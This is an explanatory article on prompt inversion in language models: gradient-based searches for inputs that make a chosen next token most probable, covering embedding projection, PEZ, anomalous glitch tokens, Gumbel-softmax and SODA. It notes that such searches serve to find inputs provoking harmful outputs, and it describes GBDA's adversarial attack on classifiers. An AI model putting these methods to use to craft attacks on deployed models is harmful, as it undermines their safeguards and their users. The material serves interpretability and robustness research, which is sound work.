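# Prompt inversion in language models: searching for the input text that makes a chosen next token most probable

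## The problem: from a chosen next token back to an input

Prompt inversion is a way of studying a language model by reversing its usual task. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In prompt inversion, a researcher picks the next word and, without changing the model, has a computer search for the input text that makes that word as probable as possible. If the word is "dog", the search might return a phrase about pets or a string of fragments that nobody would write. Researchers use the method to look for associations that a model learned in training and, with other targets, to find inputs that provoke harmful outputs.

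Papers also use "inversion" to mean prompt recovery, which is reconstructing the particular input that someone gave a model. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this sense. Prompt inversion, by contrast, accepts any input that raises the target's probability.

### From text to next-token probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Barolo (2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens in *From Tokens To Agents*, an introduction to language models for researchers in other fields. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model still used in much of this research, has 50,257. Every token has an ID number, but the numbering is arbitrary, so tokens 5847 and 5848 may have nothing in common. The model therefore first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers,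 in a table. Training tends to give similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts.

The embeddings then pass through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic are the model's weights, and training sets them. Out of the last layer comes one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

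p(y | x) = exp(z_y) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here x is the input, y is the token of interest, z_y is its logit, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, a model that has processed "The study found that" might assign a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. Always choosing the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

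Training and inversion both use gradients. The gradient of a quantity is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, and each slope is the change in the quantity per small change in that number. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to make the correct next token more probable, while inversion keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input. Because the weights are fixed, any rise in the target's probability must come from the input, so the resulting prompt is evidence about that particular model. The researcher needs the weights to compute the gradient, and so can't compute it for a model that is reachable only through a company's chat window.

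### The size of the search

Write V for the vocabulary, n for the length of the prompt in tokens, and y for the target token. The problem is then

x* = argmax over x in Vⁿ of log p(y | x)

The goal is to find the sequence of n tokens that gives the target the highest log-probability. Using the logarithm makes the arithmetic easier and does not change which prompt is best, since the logarithm rises whenever the probability does.

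GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows 50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, ten-token prompts. A computer testing a thousand prompts a second would get through every one-token prompt in under a minute and every two-token prompt in about a month, but three-token prompts would take about four thousand years. Skapars and colleagues therefore treat brute force as impractical beyond a single token. Newer, larger vocabularies increase the number of possible prompts further. Qwen-2.5, a family of open Chinese models, has 151,936 tokens, which allows nearly 10⁵² ten-token prompts.

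There is hope of finding a good prompt in a space that large because many different texts can lead to the same next token, as Denamganaï and Subr (2026) point out in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, and the search needs to find only one that works well. Gradients help by showing which changes to the input look promising.

The search is difficult because gradients describe small changes, while text can only change by whole tokens. Token IDs are separate whole numbers, so the embedding lookup has no derivative with respect to them. An embedding can be changed slightly, but the resulting vector usually won't match any token. Researchers have tried three ways around this. The first is to optimise the embeddings and convert them to tokens afterwards. The second is to let each position hold a blend of all the tokens and gradually shift the blend towards a single token.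 The third is to use real tokens throughout and use gradients only to shortlist replacements.

None of these searches is guaranteed to find x*. A search returns the best sequence it found, called the optimised prompt, and a second run from another starting point may well return a different one.

### What to maximise

Log-probability is the natural objective, but some researchers maximise the raw logit and others a margin between logits, and the choice can change which prompt scores highest. In a toy vocabulary of "dog", "cat" and "car", with "dog" as the target, one prompt gives logits of 3, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. A second prompt gives logits of 5, 5 and 0. The logit for "dog" is two higher than before, but its probability falls to about 0.50 because the logit for "cat" is three higher. A third prompt, with logits of 2, −1 and −1, gives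 "dog" its lowest logit of the three but its highest probability, about 0.91.

| Logits (dog, cat, car) | Raw logit of "dog" | Probability of "dog" | Log-probability | Margin over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 3 | 0.70 | −0.35 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 2, −1, −1 | 2 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 3 |

A search on the raw logit would rank the second prompt first and the third last, while a search on log-probability would reverse that order. A prompt that added ten to every logit in the vocabulary would also raise the chosen token's raw logit by ten without changing any token's probability.

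The slopes account for the difference. If the objective is the raw logit of "dog", its slope is 1 with respect to that logit and 0 with respect to all the others, so the search doesn't penalize a prompt that also raises the logit of "cat". For log-probability, the slope is 1 − p(y | x) with respect to the target's logit and −p(v | x) with respect to the logit of each rival v. For the first prompt in the table, these slopes are about +0.30 for "dog", −0.26 for "cat" and −0.04 for "car". The search therefore pushes down hardest on the logit of the most probable rival, and all the slopes approach 0 as the target's probability approaches 1.

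The same calculation shows why researchers usually take the logarithm. Each slope of the plain probability equals the corresponding slope of the log-probability multiplied by p(y | x). At the start of a search from random tokens, the target may have a probability of one in fifty thousand or less, which makes the slopes so small that a simple optimiser makes almost no progress. In practice, programs compute the log-probability directly from the logits, as the target's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials. *JET* (2026), a paper on scoring candidate answers, uses this form and subtracts the largest logit first, so that no exponential is too large for the computer to store.

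The practice of maximising the raw logit comes from work on image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into classes such as "goldfish" or "flamingo". In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for images that such a network would score highly for a given class. They maximised the raw class score because they wanted an image of the class itself, and a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. Maximising the probability instead gave less striking pictures. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also got better-looking images from logits, but they were less sure of the reason. They thought it might simply be harder to optimise through the softmax function. They tried the log-sum-exp form as a remedy and found it no better than the plain probability.

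The argument against using probability is weaker for a next token. Ruling out alternatives is a large part of how text makes a word likely. The article "an" helps "umbrella" partly by making "parasol" and "tent" nearly impossible, and a method that ignored this would miss part of how the model predicts. However, a high probability does not show whether the prompt is strongly connected to the target or only rules out the alternatives.

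Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, used the margin, which is the target's logit minus the logit of the most likely alternative. A positive margin means the target is the model's top prediction, so greedy decoding would produce it. In one of their searches on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, the target was "dog" and the prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" had a margin of −1.58. Replacing the final "a" with "your" raised the margin to 0.97, making "dog" the top prediction.

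The margin only loosely determines the target's probability. A margin of m limits that probability to at most 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so "dog" could have had at most about 0.17 before that replacement and 0.73 after it. But the margin guarantees almost no minimum probability. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a target whose logit was exactly one higher than every other token's would have a margin of 1 and a probability of about 0.00005. Trained models rarely spread their predictions that evenly, but this extreme case illustrates the difference between two meanings of "most probable". A positive margin means that the target is more probable than any other token after this prompt. Maximising log-probability means searching for the prompt that makes the target more probable than any other prompt does. A prompt can satisfy either condition without the other.

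### Targets of more than one token

Many words, and nearly all phrases, take up several tokens. The objective extends to them through the chain rule of probability, which *Context Collapse* (2026) sets out in its introduction to language models: the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a target y₁, …, y_m,

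log p(y | x) = Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y₁, …, y_{i−1})

The score for the third target token assumes that the first two are already in place. The researcher supplies them regardless of what the model would have produced, a practice known as teacher forcing. This also saves computation. These models compute a prediction at every position of their input, so the program can append the target to the prompt and score all the target tokens in one run.

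Teacher forcing creates a small mismatch between a prompt's score and what the model generates on its own. Suppose prompt A gives the two tokens of a target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, with another token at 0.6 in the second position, while prompt B gives the target tokens 0.55 each. Prompt A has the higher summed log-probability, since its product is 0.36 against 0.30 for prompt B. But under greedy decoding, prompt A produces the wrong second token and prompt B produces the whole target.

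Skapars and colleagues avoid this with an objective that takes the difference between the highest probability and the target token's probability at each target position, then sums these differences. The sum is zero exactly when every target token has the highest probability at its position, which is when greedy decoding reproduces the target, barring ties. Denamganaï and Subr, whose targets are 20 tokens long, use teacher forcing during the search, then let the model generate greedily from the finished prompt and measure how much of the target appears in order. A teacher-forcing score alone is weaker evidence that a prompt produces a phrase than a test of the model's own output.

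### Banning the target token

Thompson and colleagues found that when the search could use any token, the optimised prompt frequently just repeated the target several times. Repetition does make the target more probable, because a word that has occurred once in ordinary writing is likelier to occur again, and language models learn to continue repetitions. A passage that consists of "dog dog dog dog", for example, will probably carry on in the same way. But this works for almost any target, so it reveals very little about "dog" in particular.

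The usual remedy is to ban the target and its variants from the prompt. Thompson and colleagues rejected every prompt that contained the letters "dog" in sequence, in upper or lower case. If they had banned only the target token, the search could have switched to a variant, since vocabularies commonly hold separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Checking the letters also catches the word when it is split across tokens, as in "do" followed by "g", but it rejects prompts with unrelated words such as "dogma" too.

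Banning the target word from the prompt still allows near-equivalents. Several of the best prompts found for "dog" open with "canine", which a researcher may consider another trivial answer or a finding, depending on what they hoped to learn. A stricter ban could also cover synonyms, translations and misspellings, but there is no obvious place to stop, and each addition changes the problem by shrinking the set of prompts to search. An optimised prompt for "dog" under the original ban is the best that the search found among texts without the word, so two methods can be compared fairly only if both worked under the same ban.

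Longer targets allow a more elaborate version of the trick, in which the prompt contains the whole target and an instruction to repeat it. Denamganaï and Subr did not forbid this, but they checked afterwards how many tokens the prompts and targets shared. They found overlap well below 20% for every method they tested and concluded that none relied on copying. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against partial copying, since a prompt could include two or three of the least predictable tokens from a 20-token target and still pass the check.

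### From image classifiers to text

Optimising an input to find out what a network responds to predates modern language models. Simonyan and colleagues credit the idea to a 2009 technical report by Dumitru Erhan and others, and applied it to a network that had learned a thousand classes of photograph. They started from a blank image, computed the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel, adjusted the pixels, and repeated, with a penalty to keep pixel values from growing too large. By 2017 the technique was called feature visualisation. Olah and colleagues started from random noise and argued that optimisation, unlike looking through real photographs, can separate what causes a network's response from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. They also found that without some constraint the search mostly produced noise to which the network responded strongly, and the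 same problem later arose with text.

Tokens, unlike pixels, do not vary smoothly, which held back the transfer to language. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, made an early attempt with a small network trained to predict the next word of image captions. They optimised five-word inputs for individual output words and compared them with the best five-word sequences from a collection of real captions. For "umbrella", the best real sequence, "a woman sitting under an", scored 13.28, while the optimised input, "campbell lawn raincoat under an", scored 17.54. For "race", the captions yielded only references to horse racing, but the optimised input mixed horses with motorcycles, which suggests that the network associated the word with both.

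These scores are raw logits, so although the search beat the captions on its own objective, "umbrella" may not have become any more probable. The network was also tiny by later standards. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) experimented with BERT, a much larger model that Google had trained to fill in missing words. In 2024, Thompson and colleagues judged that the approach had failed on BERT but worked moderately well on smaller models.

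*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a February 2023 blog post by Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), made next-token inversion familiar to people who work on AI safety. The post became better known for its other half, which describes a collection of strange tokens that GPT models could not repeat. Rumbelow and Watkins used "prompt generation" to mean searching for inputs that maximise the probability of a chosen completion, and they introduced it with an example from image classification. An image optimised for the class "goldfish" has scales and fins, they observed, although it does not look like a photograph of a goldfish. If it had shown only water, the researcher would know that the classifier had learned to detect the surroundings instead of the fish.

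They hoped to check language models in the same way. Their examples included optimised inputs for the token " girl", which they presented with a remark about the state of the internet that had led to them. The remark implies that the prompts reflect the training text, but a handful of examples is weak evidence for that. Because tokens are discrete, they searched among embeddings instead, while steering the vectors back towards those of real tokens.

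## Starting from noise in embedding space

A search in embedding space skips the embedding-table lookup and feeds vectors directly to the model's first layer. These vectors need not match any token's embedding. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per vector, so a ten-token prompt becomes 7,680 adjustable numbers, and the target token's log-probability has a derivative with respect to each one.

### The search step by step

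1. Draw n random vectors e₁, …, e_n, one for each position in the prompt.
2. Run the frozen model on these vectors and compute log p(y | e₁, …, e_n) for the target token y.
3. Compute the gradient of that log-probability with respect to every vector. One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes at once.
4. Move each vector a small step uphill: e_i ← e_i + η ∂log p/∂e_i, where η is the step size.
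5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the log-probability stops rising.
6. Project, which means replacing each vector with the nearest token's embedding, and read off the tokens.

The score from step 5 is for the vectors, so the researcher has to run the model again on the projected tokens to get the prompt's score.

The noise in step 1 should have roughly the same scale as real embeddings, which differs between models. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, the technical follow-up to their blog post, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) measured how far token embeddings lie from their mean, the centroid. The average distance was about 3.39 in the smallest GPT-2 and 1.84 in the largest.

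A search that stops before step 6 yields a soft prompt. Soft prompts can be very effective, but nobody can read them, and they don't carry over to a model with a different embedding table.

### Why the best vectors lie between tokens

These steps do not favour real tokens, and the model can process any vector. For the best vector to be a token's embedding, all 768 slopes at that position would normally have to be zero at that embedding. There is no reason to expect this, because training adjusts a token's embedding to suit all the texts in which the token occurs, and the peak for one particular next token will generally be somewhere else.

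Poerner and colleagues ran gradient ascent directly on the embeddings in their caption model and found that the optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 with the embedding of the nearest real word. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so 0.24 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees. After projection, the prompts did worse than the best sequences from real captions.

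However, a cosine of 0.24 is closer than it looks, because the caption model's embeddings had 1,024 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. *Language Model Features*, an online series of experiments, raises a similar objection. In Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, an optimised vector had a much higher cosine with its nearest token, "calling", than "calling" has with "called".

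The same series tests projection more directly, and projection does badly. Trying every one-token input on the smallest GPT-2 takes about two seconds, so gradient search can be compared with the true answer. For four neurons in that model, complete search found tokens such as "Pwr", "Claud" and "Peb", while gradient search on the embedding led to "for", "im", "G" and "$". The targets were neurons inside the model, but a search that targets a next token also has to convert vectors back to tokens.

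Embedding vectors that don't match any token can still produce fluent output. *Mapping the semantic void* prompted GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, to define such vectors. The definitions varied with the vector's distance from the centroid, and a few odd topics recurred, such as holes and small, flat, yellowish-white things. The model evidently doesn't treat a vector between tokens as a simple blend of the meanings of nearby tokens, so a high score for such a vector is weak evidence about those tokens.

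### How projection can destroy the result

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, x and y, and an input at (x, y) has the score −(x − 1)² − 25(y − 1)². The best possible input is (1, 1), with a score of 0. The vocabulary contains only two tokens, A and B.

| Token | Embedding | Distance from the optimum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1.5) | 0.5 | −6.25 |
| B | (2.2, 1) | 1.2 | −1.44 |

Projection from the optimum picks A because it is nearer, although B scores much better. Moving away from the optimum in the y direction worsens the score 25 times as much as moving the same distance in the x direction, but ordinary distance weights both directions equally.

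More optimisation can even make the final prompt worse. If the search starts at (3, 0) with a step size of 0.01, each update halves the remaining gap in y and shrinks the gap in x by 2%. The nearest token is B through step 69 but A at step 70, so the score after projection drops from −1.44 to −6.25, even though the vector's own score has risen to about −0.24.

In a real model, this can happen in hundreds of dimensions and at every position of the prompt. Replacing one vector also changes which vectors are best at the other positions, so the errors can compound. In principle, a researcher could weight each direction by how quickly the score falls along it. Near the optimum, those weights come from the second derivatives of the score, which for 7,680 numbers form a table of about 59 million entries. The weights would also apply only close to the optimum, and the nearest tokens may be well outside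 that region.

### The BERT experiment

Bäuerle and Wexler knew of the problem when they tried to adapt feature visualisation to BERT, so they used the Gumbel-softmax trick to optimise a blend of tokens instead of raw embeddings. Their target was a single neuron inside BERT, and they started each search from one of the ten sentences in a large collection that activated that neuron most, rather than from noise.

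Even with that head start, the search was unreliable. One successful run raised a neuron's activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence quickly turned into gibberish. Other runs failed to get back to their starting activation. Letting the search change only one word made success more likely, but the search was still unreliable.

Bäuerle and Wexler traced individual runs and found two likely causes. For one sentence, testing the whole vocabulary showed that "hands" activated the neuron most. But the search had given "hands" a very low weight in the blend, and as the blend narrowed towards a single token, only the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles" remained, none of which activated the neuron much. In another case, the word "for" produced a high activation, but the tokens with the most similar embeddings did not. Gradients are useful when the score rises gradually towards a good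 token, but "for" was more like an isolated spike. A search over raw embeddings would have the same difficulty with such a token.

Bäuerle and Wexler got better results, especially for early layers, when they targeted the activations of an entire layer instead of a single neuron. They recorded these activations for a known sentence, then started from a random sentence and searched for an input that would reproduce them. This may have worked better because a whole layer gives the search much more information than one neuron. Single neurons may also be poor targets. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) found that individual neurons in BERT do not represent clear-cut units such as words. For both reasons, the experiment is stronger evidence against inverting neurons than against inverting next-token predictions, where the target is a definite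 token.

### Keeping the vectors near real tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins kept the continuous search but combined regularisation, a penalty that discourages unwanted solutions, with explicit constraints that hold the vectors close to real tokens. Rumbelow gave more detail in online comments. The search starts from the centres of clusters of similar tokens, or from points close to the target, instead of from pure noise. It keeps every vector at length 1, after rescaling the token embeddings to match. It also penalises each vector's distance from the nearest token. One way to write such an objective is

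log p(y | e₁, …, e_n) − λ Σ_i min_v ‖e_i − E_v‖²

where E_v is the rescaled embedding of token v, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For targets of several tokens, Rumbelow optimised the average probability of the target tokens, which took far longer to produce good prompts.

Fixing the length of the vectors prevents the search from raising the score by making them much longer or shorter than any embedding, and Rumbelow reported that this improved performance. However, GPT-2's embeddings vary in length, so a score computed with rescaled vectors may not hold for the original tokens.

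In the two-dimensional example, the distance penalty leads to the right token, B, only if it is strong enough. With λ = 1, the best penalised point is still closest to A. Once λ exceeds about 6.2, the best point is near B. Even at λ = 10, there is a lower peak near A, at about (1, 1.14), and a search that starts beside A will stop there. A very strong penalty gives almost every token its own peak, so the outcome depends heavily on the starting point.

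The starting point also affects how the resulting prompts should be interpreted. A search that starts close to the embedding of "dog" starts among words related to dogs, so if the final prompt contains such words, they may partly reflect the starting point.

Rumbelow and Watkins argued that the method is possible only because related tokens tend to lie close together, which a gradient search can exploit. Bäuerle and Wexler's example of "for" shows that nearby tokens can still have very different effects.

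### PEZ: taking the gradient at real tokens

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, proposed PEZ, a method that never runs the model on a vector between tokens. PEZ maintains a list of continuous vectors, P, which starts as the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens. At each step, it projects P to the nearest tokens, P′, and computes the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the continuous vectors:

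P′ = Proj(P)

P ← P + η ∇_{P′} log p(y | P′)

A final projection gives the prompt. Wen and colleagues wrote the method for a general loss function, and the second line adapts it to a single target token. They borrowed the idea from research on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. Those networks train better if the program keeps a continuous copy of the weights than if it rounds them after every update.

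The continuous vectors accumulate small changes that rounding would discard. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient at A is (0, −25), so a step of size 0.01 leads from A to (1, 1.25). A is still the nearest token, so a method that projects after every update returns to A and repeats the same step. PEZ keeps the change of 0.25 and adds another at each step. After seven steps, its vector is at (1, −0.25), which is closer to B, the better token.

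The gradient at B pulls PEZ's vector to the left, and after two more steps the nearest token is A again. The search keeps switching between the two, so a program should record the best prompt so far and return that instead of the last one. To select a prompt in their language-model experiments, Wen and colleagues tested the current one on separate examples every 100 steps. They used step sizes of 0.1 to 0.5 for PEZ, but 1 to 10 for two rival methods that project after every update and can get stuck if their steps are too short.

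In one experiment, Wen and colleagues searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 Large classify film reviews as positive or negative. PEZ prompts reached about 88% accuracy, compared with 81% for the bare template and 93% for a soft prompt. The two rival methods also reached about 88%, so PEZ had no clear advantage on the model it had optimised the prompts for. Restricting the search to real tokens lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. They also cite earlier research in which projecting a finished soft prompt onto real tokens severely reduced its performance.

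None of the methods produced coherent English in these experiments. PEZ computes its gradients at real tokens, but it doesn't restrict which tokens can appear next to each other. The gradient also describes only the effect of a small move away from a token, while PEZ uses it to jump to a different one.

### The discovery of anomalous tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins came across " SolidGoldMagikarp" while exploring the embedding space for their prompt search. They had sorted the token embeddings into groups with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. To see what each group had in common, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. They kept finding the same few tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens had no apparent connection to the groups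 whose centres they were nearest to, and rarely belonged to them.

These tokens are close to the centroid of the vocabulary. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is about 0.06 from the centroid, while the average token is about 1.00 away. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a point near the middle is relatively close to almost everything. Two tokens that are each 1.00 from the centroid in perpendicular directions are about 1.4 apart, but each is only about 1.0 from " SolidGoldMagikarp". A reader of the follow-up post identified this as hubness, the tendency of a few points in high-dimensional data to be the nearest neighbours of many others.

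Hubness creates a further problem for projection. Many anomalous tokens lie near GPT-J's centroid, so a random vector at a typical distance from the centroid will probably be closer to one of them than to any ordinary token. A search that drifts away from real tokens could therefore end in a prompt full of strings like " SolidGoldMagikarp", whatever the target. The risk depends on the model, since many anomalous tokens are also near the centroid in the smallest GPT-2 but are among the farthest from it in the largest.

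The tokens became famous because of how OpenAI's models responded to them. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". An older GPT-3 model responded to other anomalous tokens with evasions, insults or unrelated words. Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens and found 374 that caused problems. They classified 133 as truly weird. Many of the other 241 were fragments of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty".

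In a later test, they showed models three examples of copying a string and then gave them a new string to copy. GPT-J copied only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but it copied all 100 ordinary English words and all 100 nonsense strings. The model could evidently copy unfamiliar text made of familiar tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a partial explanation. The vocabulary came from scraped web content, and many of the strange strings look like Reddit usernames, code from online shops or logs from computer games. The models' training text was more selective and may have left out those sources. A string could then be common enough to get its own token but too rare in training for the model to learn what to do with it. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* fits this account. It reports that GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions reacted to the tokens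 much as their base models did, which suggests that the odd behaviour dates from the original training.

### What later research established

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, confirmed that such tokens are widespread and that rarity in training is the main cause. They used the embeddings to rank tokens by how likely they were to be under-trained, then tested the top 2% with repetitive prompts that should make a normal token very probable. A token failed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary failed. In OLMo, whose training data is public, the embedding measures closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training.

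Comparisons between models also support the explanation. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three use the GPT-2 vocabulary. Land and Bartolo think the training data for GPT-J and Phi-2 was less similar to the text used to build that vocabulary. They found 200 under-trained tokens among 999 candidates in GPT-J and 67 in the largest GPT-2. They found only 10 among 993 in GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers used the same dataset to build the vocabulary and train the model.

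Some of these tokens are by-products of how developers build a vocabulary. The usual algorithm repeatedly merges common pairs of tokens into longer ones and keeps the intermediate pieces. " TheNitrome" remains in GPT-2's vocabulary as a step towards " TheNitromeFan", even though it rarely occurs alone. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two vocabularies that shared their first 90%. The one that filled the rest with multi-word tokens had far fewer under-trained tokens than the one that continued with word pieces.

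Land and Bartolo's analysis also explains part of the geometry. GPT-J has separate embedding tables for input and output, so training hardly changes the input embedding of a token that never appears. It stays near its small initial value or shrinks towards zero. GPT-2 uses one table for both, and each training step pushes the embeddings of all unseen tokens in a similar direction because those tokens are never the correct prediction. This explains why they group together, but not why the group is near the centroid in the smallest GPT-2 and far from it in the largest.

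Researchers now use gradients to search for these tokens. GlitchMiner, for example, looks for tokens that leave a model highly uncertain about its prediction, according to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025). *GlitchPatch* (2026) aims to repair such tokens in frozen models by changing how the affected text splits into tokens. For prompt inversion, it is simpler to remove under-trained tokens from the candidates before projection.

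## Optimising a distribution over tokens

Raw-embedding searches lose so much at projection because nothing keeps the vectors close to token embeddings during the search. Another approach gives each prompt position a probability distribution over the vocabulary and feeds the model the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. If one token has all the probability, the average is exactly that token's embedding, so the search can in principle finish on real text.

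The search adjusts one score for every token at every position, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Prompt logits" is a convenient name for these scores, which are separate from the logits that the model outputs. If θ_{i,v} is the prompt logit of token v at position i, and E_v is the token's embedding, the model receives

e_i = Σ_v π_{i,v} E_v, where π_i = softmax(θ_i)

Every operation here is smooth, so the program can compute the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to the prompt logits. A ten-token prompt for GPT-2 has 502,570 logits, whereas a search over the smallest GPT-2's embeddings adjusts only 7,680 numbers. When the optimisation ends, the program takes the most probable token at each position.

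### Why a blend can outscore its tokens

Suppose each embedding is a single number x, and the target token's log-probability is −5x² − 0.1. The vocabulary has three tokens: A at −1, B at 1 and C at 0.8.

| Input | x | Log-probability of target | Probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −5.1 | 0.006 |
| B | 1 | −5.1 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.8 | −3.3 | 0.037 |
| Half A, half B | 0 | −0.1 | 0.90 |

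The equal blend of A and B makes the target 90% probable, although each token alone gives it less than 1%. A search that reaches this blend will stop, because the slope at x = 0 is zero. Converting the blend to a single token then gives A or B, because C, the best single token, has no weight in it. Bäuerle and Wexler's search on BERT failed similarly, giving very little weight to "hands", the best word for their neuron.

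A real vocabulary offers far more blends of this kind. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but only 768 numbers per embedding, so countless blends produce the same vector. The objective does not favour blends that are close to a single token.

### Gumbel noise and temperature

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed a general way to use gradients with random choices between categories. It starts from a method that draws each token with exactly its assigned probability. This method adds an independent noise value g = −log(−log u) to each token's score, where u is a random number between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the highest total.

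Picking the highest total has no useful derivative, so Jang and colleagues replaced it with a softmax. For a prompt, the weights become

w_{i,v} = exp((θ_{i,v} + g_{i,v}) / τ) / Σ_u exp((θ_{i,u} + g_{i,u}) / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The model receives the blend with weights w, and the program draws new noise at every step. This noise makes the search try the tokens in the distribution instead of only their average. The temperature controls how closely each draw resembles a single token. One token gets almost all the weight when the temperature is near zero, and all tokens get nearly equal weight when it is very high.

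The equal distribution over A and B shows the effect. Its average log-probability over many draws depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Average log-probability of target |
|---|---|
| 100 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −1.77 |
| 0.1 | −4.60 |
| Approaching 0 | −5.10 |

A distribution with all its weight on C scores −3.3 at every temperature. C therefore beats the blend at a temperature of 0.1, as it should, but still loses to it at a temperature of 1.

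### Bias and variance

Ideally, the search would follow the gradient of the average score of real prompts drawn from the distribution. The Gumbel-softmax estimate of this gradient is biased because it scores blends of tokens instead of real tokens, and it has variance because it changes with each random draw of the noise.

Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but increases the variance, because a small change in the noise can switch nearly all the weight from one token to another. Jang and colleagues started at a high temperature and lowered it gradually, stopping short of zero. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which introduced the same distribution independently, did not find gradual lowering important in its experiments. It also states that the gradients are biased for the original discrete problem but unbiased for the smoothed one.

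An older method, REINFORCE, avoids the bias. It draws real tokens and raises the probability of those that score well, without using gradients through the model, but its estimates vary so much that it needs many samples. The "straight-through" version of the Gumbel-softmax gives the model only the token with the most weight, but computes gradients as if the model had received the blend. This resembles PEZ, with prompt logits in place of continuous vectors.

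### GBDA: an early attack on text classifiers

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) used the Gumbel-softmax to find altered texts that a classifier would get wrong. Its method, GBDA, adjusts the prompt logits using batches of noisy draws. The objective also rewards fluency and similarity in meaning to the original text. GBDA cut a BERT news-topic classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%.

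Even when the search reaches a good score, some texts drawn from the finished distribution fail, because the score is computed on blends of tokens and not on the texts themselves. Guo and colleagues therefore drew texts and tested each on the classifier until one worked or they reached a limit. They could also try the texts on other models whose weights they did not have. But such an attack succeeds if the classifier makes any mistake, which is a much looser requirement than making a particular next token most probable.

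Wang, Wang and Shang (2025) argued in *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* that GBDA has the wrong objective for finding a prompt, because it improves the average performance of all the prompts the distribution might produce, while a researcher needs only one good prompt. GBDA also has no safeguard against bad steps, so its results can suddenly get much worse.

Their alternative keeps one sampled prompt, proposes a change at one position at a time, and accepts the change only if it scores better than other recent proposals. In tests on text classification prompts with GPT-2 Large, it beat the plain Gumbel-softmax on all six datasets. The largest gap was on DBPedia, a collection of encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories, where it reached 70.8% accuracy against 50.1%. With OPT-350M, a smaller model, it won on only four of the six.

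### SODA: forcing the blend towards one token

Skapars and colleagues left out the noise and used other means to concentrate the distribution. Their algorithm is called SODA, for Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam. "One-hot" describes a distribution with all its weight on one token, and Adam is a widely used optimiser. SODA works as follows:

1. Set every prompt logit to zero, so that each position starts as an equal blend of the whole vocabulary.
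2. Apply a softmax with a low temperature, usually 0.05, and run the model on the resulting blends.
3. Update the prompt logits with Adam, then shrink them all towards zero by a fixed percentage. This shrinking is called weight decay.
4. Every 50 steps, clear Adam's record of past gradients. Every 1,500 steps, restart the prompt as well.
5. Stop when the most probable tokens, fed to the model as ordinary text, produce the target output.

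The low temperature makes the distribution very sensitive to small differences between prompt logits. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a token whose prompt logit is 1 higher than all the others gets 99.99% of the weight. Weight decay shrinks the prompt logits at every step, so a token that gets a high logit early keeps it only while the gradient continues to push it up. The decay was 10% per step for the smallest model and 2% to 4% for the others.

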